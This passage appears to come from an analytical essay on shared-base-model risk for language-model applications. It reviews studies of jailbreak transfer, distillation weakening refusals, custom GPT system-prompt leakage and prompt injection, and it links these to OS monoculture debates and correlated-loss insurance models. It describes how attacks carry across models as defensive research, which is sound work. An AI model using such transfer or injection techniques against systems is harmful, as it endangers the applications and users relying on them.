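| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.072 | 1.21 | 4.072 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1, then Opus 4.6 | 1.728 | 1.01 | 3.824 | 1.40 |

Most of the fall came with Opus 4.6 in the group of six and with DeepSeek-R1 in the group of eight. Since Opus always came second, we can't tell from these figures which teacher does more harm. Even before any distillation, little more than one attack on average was enough to break half of the six models.

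The researchers also followed a group of ten small models as they trained on R1's outputs. SAR at 85% coverage, which for ten models means breaking nine, fell by 15.0%. Individual robustness, or one minus the attack success rate, fell by 5.3%. SAR dropped noticeably after a twentieth of one pass through the training data, while individual robustness did so only after three twentieths. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that SAR gives earlier warning of a group's shared risk.

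The same trend appeared with other kinds of attack. However, one test of models distilled from Opus used 25 requests before distillation and 22 after it, so some of the change could come from the difference in requests. For the main tests, the paper also gives the number of requests as 100 in one table and 25 in another, and calls the teacher Opus 4.5 in some places and Opus 4.6 in others.

### Shared flaws or weaker models

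SAR can fall because each model has become easier to break, even if the models share no flaws. Suppose each input an attacker tries has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of ten models. With 5,000 inputs to choose from, the attacker can almost certainly break all ten models using two or three. Now suppose fine-tuning weakens each model, raising the chance to 50%, but the models still fail independently. About one input in a thousand will break all ten at once, and the attacker will almost certainly have one, so SAR at full coverage falls from 0.2 or 0.3 to 0.1.

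The attack success rate in this example is 100% both before and after because it measures only whether some input works, not how many do. So even the digit experiment, where SAR fell and the success rate did not change, doesn't rule out that each student became easier to break. Comparing the 15.0% fall in SAR with the 5.3% fall in individual robustness doesn't rule this out either, because the two are on different scales and need not move together even when models fail independently.

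Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even without a shared teacher, and studies summarised in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) show that the choice of examples matters. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on a filtered selection of harmless recordings raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

Distillation can have this effect too. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that jailbreaks worked more often after models were trained on a teacher's safe responses, which was meant to make them safer. Leaving borderline refusals out of the training data improved the results substantially. The loss in safety can also be small. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that six models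 distilled from R1 identified risky content with 74.00% accuracy, compared with 76.17% before distillation.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues make this problem more serious by counting a model that fails on the unmodified request as compromised without any attack. If distillation leaves two of six models answering harmful requests outright, the other four need at most four attacks, whether or not the models share a flaw. The appendix doesn't include the number of models that failed this way or what SAR would be without them.

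The paper describes the six original models in the R1 comparison as "base, not safety-aligned", so they had few trained refusals to lose. The fall in their SAR may have a different cause. A base model often continues a text instead of answering it, and a classifier would probably judge a rambling continuation harmless. After training on a teacher's answers, the same model might give a clear and harmful reply to an attack that had previously produced nonsense.

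Testers could separate shared flaws from general weakness by shuffling their results. They would record which inputs break each model, then randomly reassign those successes among the inputs. The same number of inputs would break each model, but any overlap beyond chance would disappear. If it took far fewer attacks to compromise the real group than the shuffled one, the models would be failing together more than their individual weakness explains. A second control would give each student a different teacher but the same number of examples. If SAR fell just as much, sharing a teacher would not explain the drop.

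### Shared teachers and shared base models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) gives better evidence that a teacher and its student come to share vulnerabilities. The researchers distilled a teacher into a student from a different model family in three pairs, for example from a Llama model into a Qwen model. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus 5,120 of its own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong against the distilled student worked better on the teacher than attacks that were strong against the original student. Weaker refusals in the teacher can't explain this, because the teacher was not retrained.

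Two students of the same teacher would presumably also grow more alike, but Angell and colleagues did not measure transfer between students. They found that distilling one Llama model into a smaller one hardly changed how similarly the two represented text. A shared teacher may therefore add little similarity between models that already have a common origin.

The groups of models in the SAR experiments share teachers but not necessarily a base model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a shared base. They used three base models trained on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders, producing 150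 models with a billion weights each. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, and compared how often pairs of models failed to refuse the same prompts.

| What two models share | Correlation of failure rates across prompts | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
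| Training data, but not the base model | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Here, a prompt "reliably" breaks a model if it works at least nine times in ten. The correlations are corrected for sampling noise. Sharing weights mattered much more than sharing the data behind them. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated a training run with the same seed, the correlation between models built on the original and on the repeats was only 0.844. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best against both models in 67% of pairs with the same base, but in only 27% of pairs with different bases but the same data.

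This supports the idea that applications on one base model fail together, but a second base may not offer much protection. Attackers will use their strongest inputs. On the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model, a model with the same data but a different base failed only about 7% less often, and one with different data about 8% less often. A group with several base models could therefore still have a low SAR. However, all 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety examples, and strong jailbreaks might carry over less well between competing developers' products.

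The study also provides little evidence about heavily customised applications, because the copies of each base model differed only in the order of their safety examples, while real developers fine-tune on different data. The models are also far smaller than the ones most businesses use. The average failure rate was 0.528 according to the automated judge, but an audit against human labels reduced it to 0.278. A smaller check of four models using human labels still found closer agreement between copies of the same base.

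### Measuring applications on one base model

The nearest data on real applications come from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people configure with their own instructions and tools. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) found only 21 that resisted every type of attack it tested. Both these and the vulnerable ones named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo when asked which model they ran on. The study concludes that resilience depends on the developer's practices and not on the base model. The answers are weak evidence, since a model can misidentify itself. But if they are right, the application layer made at least a few products more resistant to attack.

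*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) cites a survey of the 10,000 most popular custom GPTs in which nearly 90% of system prompts, the developers' hidden instructions, remained exposed. It also cites a test of more than 200 custom GPTs in which malicious instructions had high success rates. These are again rates for individual applications, so they don't show whether one input could extract almost all of those system prompts or an attacker would need thousands of different inputs.

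To measure what a shared base contributes, researchers would need to hold the application layers fixed and change only the model underneath. They could build ten application layers, with different instructions, filters and tools, and run each on five base models from different developers, giving five groups of ten applications that share a base. For comparison, a mixed group would use the same ten layers, with two on each base. Testers would attack every group with the same methods and the same number of attempts. If two inputs broke eight of the ten applications in a shared-base group, its SAR at 80% coverage would be 0.2. If the mixed group needed five inputs, its SAR would be 0.5. Averaging over all five shared-base groups, and over many ways of assigning bases to layers in the mixed group, would keep one unusually weak model from determining the result.

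Testers would need a definition of failure that applies to every application, because some failures, such as a banking assistant transferring money, can't happen in a translation tool. They could plant a secret in each application's instructions and count any application that reveals it as compromised. They would first ask for the secret directly and report separately any application that reveals it. The definition of SAR also assumes that a model always gives the same response to the same input, but most deployed applications vary their answers. Testers could try each input ten times and count it as successful if it works at least, say, five times.

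A group built for the laboratory would still not show how much the layers vary in real products. To measure that, researchers would have to test several dozen live applications on the same version of one base model, with the owners' permission and with dummy data in place of customers' records. They would also have to finish before the provider updated the model, or their results would combine attacks on two sets of weights.

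## The argument against software monocultures and the objections to it

People in computer security argued about monoculture long before developers began building on language models. In 2002, Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that this dominance endangered society as a whole. They reasoned that identical systems share flaws, the most common system attracts the most attackers, attacks spread faster among similar machines, and repairs come too late. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

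The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case. It says the seven authors reached their conclusions independently.

### Shared flaws and local differences

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Geer and colleagues observed that the Nimda and Slammer worms could spread with little guesswork about their targets because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. A spare computer helps when the main one breaks down at random, but one attack can disable both if they share a flaw.

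Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later found fault with this reasoning. In his 2010 essay *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he points out that the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Two computers with the same operating system can have different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other.

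Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, had already answered a version of this objection. He argued that a monoculture requires only common vulnerability above some critical threshold, not identical machines. That is a fair reply, but it makes the claim harder to test, because counting Windows computers won't show where the threshold is, and Geer himself says that people may recognise it only after crossing it.

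### Why attackers favour common systems

Developing an exploit costs about the same no matter how many machines it works on. An exploit that costs $50,000 to develop and earns $1 per machine would make a profit against software running on 100,000 machines, but not against software running on 10,000.

The 2003 report only implies that common systems draw more attackers. Geer says so directly in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), his exchange with Aucsmith, arguing that Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop draws a near-monopoly of the attacks. But attackers who picked computers at random would also aim 94% of their attacks at a system with 94% of the machines, so this doesn't by itself show that they prefer popular systems. To show that popularity attracts attackers, Geer would need to find that a system's share of attacks is larger than its share of computers.

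Defenders can also weaken attackers' preference for richer targets by guarding those targets. In the two-site game, the defender usually guarded the richer site, so the attacker struck it only one time in five.

Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, raised a different objection when he debated Geer at a USENIX conference in June 2004. According to a listener's notes (chd, 2004, *USENIX '04*), Charney said that people who break into computers to steal secrets keep quiet about it to preserve their access. He didn't think monoculture was the real problem in such cases. Geer's speech contains an answer, which is that professional intruders may know of unpublished flaws, and each such flaw opens more targets when more computers run the same software. Geer also thought the many amateur attacks on a common system helped hide the professionals.

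### How far an attack spreads

Geer and colleagues worried most about cascade failure, in which each computer that falls goes on to attack others. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, later estimated how little it would take to start a cascade inside a company. He assumed that an infection, once inside, reaches every machine. If each of $y$ machines has an independent chance $x$ of catching the infection from outside, the probability that the whole company falls is

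$$1-(1-x)^y.$$

Setting this to one half gives $x = 1 - 0.5^{1/y}$. For a company with 5,000 machines, $x$ is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200. For 100,000 machines, it is about 1 in 144,000. Geer then supposed that each employee visits one website, chosen at random from the 25 million that existed. If about 3,400 of those sites were infected, the smaller company would have an even chance of being compromised. For the larger company, about 175 would be enough.

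Similarity between machines enters the formula only through the assumption that one infected machine infects all the others. Suppose the smaller company split its machines equally between two operating systems, and infections could not spread from one to the other. If each machine's risk stayed the same, the company would still have a 50% chance of losing something, but its chance of losing everything would fall to about 9%.

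Schneier's *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (2005), a blog post linking to Geer's estimate, drew several criticisms from readers. One suggested that a company could contain an infection more cheaply by dividing its network into ten parts with firewalls between them than by supporting ten operating systems. Another objected that machines with the same software don't get infected independently. Correcting for this would lower the estimate, because if infections cluster, more companies have no infected machines at the same average risk per machine. In the extreme case where either every machine in a company gets infected or none does, a risk of 1 in 7,200 per machine is also the company's risk.

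A third reader found an arithmetic error in a separate estimate. Geer says that attackers may partly control 15% of the world's desktop computers. But 30,000 new infections a day, each lasting 100 days, would mean 3 million infected computers, which is 1.5% of the 200 million he assumes.

Charney criticized the proposed remedy more than the claim of danger. Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten, reports his argument that an even split between two operating systems would do little good. Attackers would learn to write attacks that work on both, or might not need to, since the Slammer worm caused great disruption while affecting less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports his conclusion that operating systems would have to be diversified "not into two but into millions".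 Schneier agrees that two systems are little better than one, and contrasts them with the hundreds of potato varieties that protect South American farmers.

Geer's own figures give this objection some support. He cites research by Sean Gorman that found conditions worsen sharply when one platform reaches 43% of the machines communicating on a network. The 2003 report would have allowed two systems with 50% each, which puts both above that level.

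How much a second or third system helps depends on the kind of damage an attack does. A reader of Felten's account imagined three systems, each with a third of the market, and an attacker who could jam the internet with only a few per cent of all machines. A flaw in any one system would give the attacker enough machines, so variety would make the attack easier. Felten accepted this, but replied that variety would probably give some protection against attacks that erase disks, where the damage grows with the number of machines infected. Slammer jammed networks, so it is a poor guide to attacks that erase disks.

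Schneier also argues that variety can make a network weaker, because a network is often only as secure as its least secure part. Schneider (2008) explains how this happens in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, a report written with Ken Birman on a workshop held for the US Air Force. Machines within an organisation usually trust one another more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who compromises one can use that trust to reach the rest. A network with several kinds of machine has more kinds of flaw that an attacker could use to compromise the first one. The report calls this a trust attack and recommends limiting how far machines trust each other.

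This objection applies only where systems are connected. Two rival companies' customer-service assistants aren't normally connected, so a flaw in one company's base model doesn't endanger a competitor that uses a different one. But if one company passes its data through three models in turn, each may give an attacker a way in.

Most of the audience sided with Geer before and after the debate, though Charney gained some support. Felten raised his hand for both speakers. He thought monoculture was dangerous and its critics had no convincing remedy.

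### Late repairs and the advantages of uniformity

By mid-September 2003, Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches that year, about one every six days. Geer and colleagues argued that few users could keep up. Many lacked the knowledge or interest, while operators of critical systems held back because a patch can introduce new flaws. The patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm was six months old when the worm struck.

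Geer later added a finding from the security company Qualys that patching follows a half-life. In each successive interval, owners patch half of the machines that are still vulnerable, so steady patching never reaches all of them. An unpublished flaw is worse because there is no patch to install.

One objection is that a single system is easier to manage than two. Schneier argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by administrators who know each less well. In the exchange with Geer, Aucsmith argues that companies save money on buying, operating and maintaining computers by standardising, and that with several systems they would have to develop their own applications separately for each. Charney gave the example of Southwest Airlines, which flew one type of aircraft so that any pilot could fly any plane, and accepted the risk that regulators might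 ground the type.

Geer called this a bet and agreed that diversity isn't cheap. Businesses mostly made the same bet, and eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reports that they expected diversification to cost more than it was worth. The suspension of Fable 5 is an example of the bet failing, since a government order stopped every application that had no substitute for the model.

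Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, go further and recommend a monoculture as part of the defence. Their reasoning, which the 2008 workshop report sets out in more detail, depends on how attackers respond. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in setting up a machine, and the workshop's experts believed these were the most common because they were the easiest. Specialists can remove most such mistakes by preparing one configuration for everybody. In a varied network, somebody has almost certainly set up at least one machine badly.

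Attackers would then turn to flaws in the software itself. A monoculture is especially vulnerable to these technology attacks, so Birman and Schneider would combine it with automated diversity, in which a tool randomly alters each copy of a program without changing what it does. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at different memory addresses on different machines. Many exploits must direct the computer to an exact address. An address that is right on one machine is usually wrong on another, where the program crashes instead of giving the attacker control. If there were 1,000 equally likely layouts and a worm tried one address on each machine, it would take over about one machine in 1,000.

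The owners would still have to deal with the other 999 crashes. The workshop report warns that automated diversity often turns theft or tampering into an outage, which would be little help to an air force in combat. Automated diversity also gives only probabilistic protection, and the information saved after a crash can reveal the secret layout to an attacker. Researchers at the workshop described successful attacks on several such schemes. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) also caution that software diversity is not a complete solution, because its effectiveness is hard to measure reliably.

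Birman and Schneider's first step, adopting one standard configuration, makes sense if configuration mistakes are the main problem, but the workshop report says its participants had no data to confirm this. The report also predicts that once the easier routes close, attackers will move to trust attacks, which automated diversity doesn't stop.

### Why developers converge anyway

If sharing software is dangerous, users have a reason to avoid the most popular product. Felten examined this incentive in Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) and called the extra security risk of a popular product its "monoculture penalty". People may accept the penalty because a common product lets them work together easily, and this can be the right choice for society if the benefits of compatibility outweigh the added security risk.

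The market can also produce too little diversity, because each developer who adopts a base model raises the expected losses of everyone else using it. Suppose every application on a model adds $1 a year to the expected losses of each of the others. A developer who joins 1,000 existing applications takes on $1,000 a year in expected losses and weighs that against the model's advantages. Joining also adds $1,000 a year to the other developers' combined losses, which the newcomer has no reason to consider. Felten nevertheless suspected that a properly competitive market would solve the diversity problem. But the costs to others, which he also pointed out, suggest that competition alone would leave too little variety.

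Convergence can make everyone worse off even if nobody attacks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this in a model of two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither can observe that value. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two human evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

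Their theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be worth more, on average, than its second choice. Second, a firm that uses a human evaluator and hires second must do better, on average, when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm prefers to use whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better people overall if both used human evaluators.

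In an invented example of how this can happen, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. A human evaluator has a 40% chance of ranking them correctly and otherwise ranks them at random. The algorithm works the same way, but with a 43% chance of ranking them correctly. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires, allowing for the random order of hiring.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a human evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
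|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 1.220 | 1.212 |
| Algorithm | 1.244 | 1.215 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 1.215 each. If both had kept their human evaluators, each would have got 1.220. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second-ranked candidate, who is worth 1 on average, because the other firm has already hired the first. An independent evaluator sometimes spots a strong candidate whom the first firm overlooked, which raises the average to 1.04.

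The loss here is only 0.4%. It is about 4% in a three-candidate example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, and there is no loss under one standard model of ranking errors. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better by sharing the first firm's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that for any number of firms, the total value hired in equilibrium is at least half of the best achievable total. The result assumes that no candidate has a negative value and, roughly, that every source of rankings is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. This bound doesn't cover losses from a shared exploit, because the model contains no attacker.

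Developers choosing a base model aren't competing for something that only one of them can have, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Felten's account of harm to others fits their situation better, although compatibility is a weaker reason to choose the same base model, since applications on different ones can still exchange text. The hiring model does show that even if developers freely choose the same base model, that doesn't prove the choice is good for them as a group.

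### The four claims applied to base models

The claim about shared flaws holds up well for applications that call the same unmodified model, though their application layers can still block an attack, as local firewalls did with Storm. The experiment by Chang and colleagues gives some support to the objection that two systems are little better than one, because most prompts that reliably broke one model also reliably broke models with a different base and different training data.

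Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why buying a model from a second company may not add much independence. Companies often train on overlapping public data, so their models can learn the same flaws. Human programmers who work separately have a similar problem. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 programs written separately for one task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

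Popular base models probably attract attackers for the same reason popular software does, since one exploit can work on many applications. Popularity also gives the provider of a hosted model more money for defence and more traffic in which to spot attacks. But if the weights are open, an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as necessary without anyone seeing the failed attempts.

The claim about spread needs the most revision. An attacker who has found a harmful prompt can send it directly to a thousand applications at almost no cost, so the applications don't have to infect one another. Geer's formula therefore describes few of today's applications, and firewalls between them would not prevent the attack. The formula becomes more relevant when AI agents read and act on one another's messages, because one compromised agent can then reach the rest.

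Late repair is much less of a problem for a hosted model, because the provider can fix the model once and every application that calls the updated version gets the fix. Microsoft could not do this for computers it didn't control. This ease of repair is the best argument for a monoculture of hosted models. The argument is weaker when customers can stay on an older version. Some have good reason to, since a change that fixes one flaw may break an application or create a new flaw.

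A channel that can repair every system at once can also damage them all. Prospect's *when monoculture leads to monofailure* gives two examples from conventional software. In July 2024, a fault in CrowdStrike's security software left computers around the world unable to restart. In 2020, Russian hackers used a fake security update from SolarWinds to break into tens of thousands of sensitive computers. An attacker who could alter a provider's hosted model would have similar reach.

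The 2003 argument about repairs applies almost unchanged to copies of open weights, because each holder has to install the corrected model. If half of the remaining vulnerable copies were replaced every month, about 16 out of 1,000 would still be vulnerable after six months. Some holders may never replace theirs, in which case the number would level off well above zero. Holders are also protected from a bad central update, because central updates don't reach their copies.

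### What could play the part of automated diversity

Randomising memory addresses works because the exploit depends on a detail that doesn't matter to the program's users. Some attacks on language models, such as strings of apparently meaningless characters found by automated search, may depend on similar accidents. Many others are ordinary sentences that mislead the model by exploiting the same ability to follow language that makes it useful. Schneider's report describes this limit in older software, where random changes don't stop an attack that exploits what an interface is designed to do. Comet has this kind of flaw because it treats text on web pages as commands.

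A provider could train several versions of a base model from different random seeds and divide its customers among them. Chang and colleagues came close to testing this idea, since some of their base models differed only in the seed. Changing the seed stopped some attacks, but most still carried over. It also requires repeating all of the base model's training. Changing only the order of the safety examples takes far less compute, but it left the failure rates almost perfectly correlated.

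Alternatively, an application could pick one of several models at random for each request. If it has five models and an attack works on only one, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A wrong guess against randomised memory usually crashes the program, which stops the attack and may alert someone, whereas a language model that resists an attack usually returns a refusal, and the attacker can try again. Random selection would therefore need a strict limit on attempts. Where one success is enough, random selection also exposes the application to the flaws of all five models.

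Adding a different kind of check may achieve more than adding another model. Ghanem measures how far two safeguards fail together, using software that one AI system writes and another inspects. The same mathematics applies to a base model and its filter. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the model gives in to attack $x$, and $t(x)$ the probability that the filter misses it. If the two fail independently on any given attack, the average probability that an attack gets past both is

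$$E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for the model also tend to be hard for the filter. Suppose that a fifth of attacks are hard, and that the model and the filter each fail on half of those, independently of each other, and on none of the rest. Each then fails on 10% of all attacks. Multiplying the two rates gives 1% as the share of attacks that get past both, but the true share is 5%. Ghanem calls the ratio of the true share to the multiplied one, here 5, the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means the safeguards fail independently.

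Ghanem argues that different models, programs with fixed rules and formal proofs can all reduce this ratio for the kinds of flaw they cover. In a banking application, a fixed rule against payments above a certain sum works even if an attacker has misled the model, as long as the rule runs outside the model. Such rules protect only against harms the developer anticipated. Ghanem also hypothesizes that AI systems with a common origin fail together when used to build, defend and test software, but this has not been tested directly.

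Uniformity can also help detect attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose that independent copies of one program watch for attacks and warn each other. The provider of a hosted base model is well placed to do this because it can use an attack detected in one application to build a filter for all of them. The filter doesn't help the first application attacked if the damage is already done, but a single detection can protect more applications when more of them share the model.

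## How sharing a base model changes the distribution of losses

Sharing a base model can make a catastrophe far more likely without changing the average number of compromised applications. Extending the earlier example of two assistants to any number of applications shows how large this effect is.

Let $q$ be the probability that someone exploits the base model in a given year. If that happens, each of $n$ applications fails with probability $r$. If it doesn't, each fails with probability $s$ because of a separate flaw. Given whether the exploit happens, the applications fail independently. This is a common-cause model because the exploit is the only link between their failures.

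Each application's overall risk is

$$p = qr + (1-q)s,$$

so the average number that fall is $np$. Two given applications both fall with probability $qr^2 + (1-q)s^2$. Subtracting $p^2$, the probability if they were independent, gives their covariance:

$$qr^2 + (1-q)s^2 - \left[qr + (1-q)s\right]^2 = q(1-q)(r-s)^2.$$

The covariance is zero if an exploit makes no difference to an application's risk ($r=s$), and also if exploits never happen or always happen, since there is then no uncertainty about the common cause. The variance of $N$, the number that fall, is the sum of each application's own variance and the covariances of all the pairs:

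$$\text{Var}(N) = np(1-p) + n(n-1)\,q(1-q)(r-s)^2.$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of applications and the second grows roughly with the square of that number, so in a large group nearly all of the variance comes from the shared base.

### An example with 100 applications

Suppose 100 applications share a base model, with $q = 0.02$, $r = 0.8$ and $s = 0.01$. Each then has a 2.58% chance of falling in a year, so on average 2.58 of them fall per year. The average would be the same if each application had its own base model, with the same 2.58% risk and no shared flaws.

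The standard deviation of the number of losses in a year is 11.1 with the shared base and 1.6 without it. Two applications on the shared base have a correlation of 0.49, since their covariance is 0.0122 and each has a variance of 0.0251. The chance of 50 or more losses in the same year is about 2% with the shared base and about $10^{-51}$ without it.

In most years, the applications on the shared base do better. In the 98% of years without an exploit, one of them falls on average, compared with 2.58 of the separate applications. In the other 2% of years, about 80 of the applications on the shared base fall.

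According to the formula, if the developers removed every fault of their own, so that $s = 0$, the average would drop from 2.58 to 1.6, but the standard deviation would rise slightly, to 11.2. Halving $r$ to 0.4, by building application layers that more often keep working when the base model fails, would cut the standard deviation to 5.6, again assuming that the layers fail independently of each other.

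### Splitting the applications over four bases

If the applications are divided equally among four base models, each with an independent 2% chance of being exploited, the chance that at least one base model is exploited rises to $1 - 0.98^4$, or 7.8%. The chance that all four are exploited drops to $0.02^4$, or 0.000016%.

| | One base | Four bases | 100 separate bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of applications that fall | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
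| Standard deviation | 11.1 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance that at least one falls | 64% | 66% | 93% |
| Chance that 15 or more fall | 2.0% | 7.7% | practically zero |
| Chance that 50 or more fall | 2.0% | 0.003% | practically zero |

Whether the split is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the number of compromised applications. If each compromise costs one company $1 million and harms no one else, the split is no improvement, because the expected total loss is $2.58 million however the applications are divided.

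Diversification reduces expected harm when harm grows faster than the number of applications compromised. Suppose the applications run admissions for 100 hospitals. If three fail, other hospitals can take their patients, but if 80 fail, the remaining 20 cannot. If harm grows with the square of the number that fail, expected harm is about 130 with one base model, 39 with four, and 9 with a separate one for each hospital.

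If a single breach is enough to cause a disaster, diversification increases the risk. Suppose all 100 applications can read the same confidential file, so an attacker needs to compromise only one. More bases give the attacker more chances. The effect is clearest when the applications have no faults of their own ($s = 0$), where the chance of a leak is 2% with one base, 7.8% with four and 80% with 100. These figures illustrate Schneier's objection about the least secure part of a network.

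If 15 failed applications are enough to cause a disaster, four bases are worse than one, because the failure of any one of the four will usually cause it. A hundred separate bases would be much safer than either.

An insurer is in a similar position to the hospitals, because it pays all its claims out of the same capital. If it insures each application for $1 million and wants to be able to pay every claim in 99% of years, it needs $7 million when each application has its own base model, $23 million when the applications are split among four base models, and $80 million when they all share one. Expected claims are the same in all three cases, but the insurer has to pay for the extra capital and will pass that cost on in its premiums.

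The figures for four bases assume that their flaws are independent. This is doubtful, because many prompts in the experiment by Chang and colleagues broke models with different bases. Suppose half of each base's risk comes from an exploit that works on all four. Each base still has a 2% chance of falling, but the chance that all four fall together is now 1%, more than 60,000 times the earlier figure. The calculation also keeps $q$ fixed, although attackers who choose their target may work harder on a base with more applications.

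### Other models of correlated losses

The common-cause model allows only two kinds of year, but weaknesses in a base model differ in how many applications they affect. Some exploits might defeat 5% of applications and others 90%. Böhme and Kataria (2006) used two models that allow for this variation in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*.

In the beta-binomial model, all applications have the same probability of falling in a given year, but that probability varies from year to year. It is drawn at random from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Once it has been drawn, the applications fall independently. The average risk is $a/(a+b)$, and the correlation between two applications is

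$$\rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

Setting $a$ to about 0.027 and $b$ to about 1.028 reproduces the average of 2.58 and the correlation of 0.49 from the example with one base. The standard deviation is then also the same, but the distribution is very different.

| | Common-cause model | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| No application falls | 36% | 87% |
| 15 or more fall | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 or more fall | 2.0% | 1.8% |
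| 95 or more fall | practically zero | 0.15% |

So the average and the correlation don't determine the risk of a catastrophe. An insurer that would go bankrupt at 15 claims is more than twice as likely to do so under the second model as under the first, while for one that would go bankrupt at 50, the risk is about the same under both.

The second of these models, the one-factor model, gives each application a hidden level of stress. In its usual form, this is

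$$X_i = \sqrt{w}\,Z + \sqrt{1-w}\,E_i,$$

where $Z$ is a factor common to all applications, $E_i$ belongs to application $i$ alone, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The application falls if $X_i$ exceeds a threshold, which is set to give the right average risk. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between two applications' stress levels. It is not the correlation between their failures, which is usually lower.

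With an average risk of 2.58% and $w = 0.5$, an application's chance of falling is 0.3% in a year when the common factor is at its average, 23% when the factor is two standard deviations above average, and 60% when it is three above. The factor is at least two standard deviations above average in about one year in 44, and at least three above in about one year in 740.

*A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) shows how correlation affects an insurer. It uses a simpler one-factor model, in which the common factor is a single event that either happens or doesn't, such as the discovery of a flaw in standard software. The insurer covers 200 risks, each with a 20% chance of costing $1 million, so it expects to pay $40 million. If the risks were independent, the standard deviation would be under $6 million, and a loss of $100 million would be practically impossible.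 With a correlation of 0.3, such a loss becomes a real possibility, even though the expected loss is still $40 million. The insurer can charge more to cover it, but the market disappears if customers won't pay the higher premiums.

### Correlation within a firm and between firms

Böhme and Kataria also distinguished two levels of correlation. Internal correlation is the tendency of one firm's systems to fail together, and global correlation is the tendency of different firms to suffer losses together. Insider attacks have high internal and low global correlation, because an employee who sabotages an employer's computers may damage many of them at once but does not affect other firms. Windows worms have high global correlation because they hit many firms at once.

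*On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) explains that correlation within a firm (internal correlation) influences whether the firm seeks insurance, and correlation across firms (global correlation) influences what the insurer charges. A firm whose computers fail one at a time can pay for each repair, but a firm that could lose all of them in a day has good reason to insure. An insurer can afford to cover that firm if the insurer's other customers are unlikely to claim on the same day. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) summarises the conclusion that cyber insurance best suits risks with high internal and low global correlation, and that system managers should emphasise diversity of platforms.

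A popular base model makes losses more correlated, both within a firm and across an insurer's customers. A firm that uses one model for customer service, coding and accounts could lose all three at once, so it has more reason to want insurance. But an insurer whose other customers use the same model could have to pay many claims at once, which gives it more reason to refuse cover.

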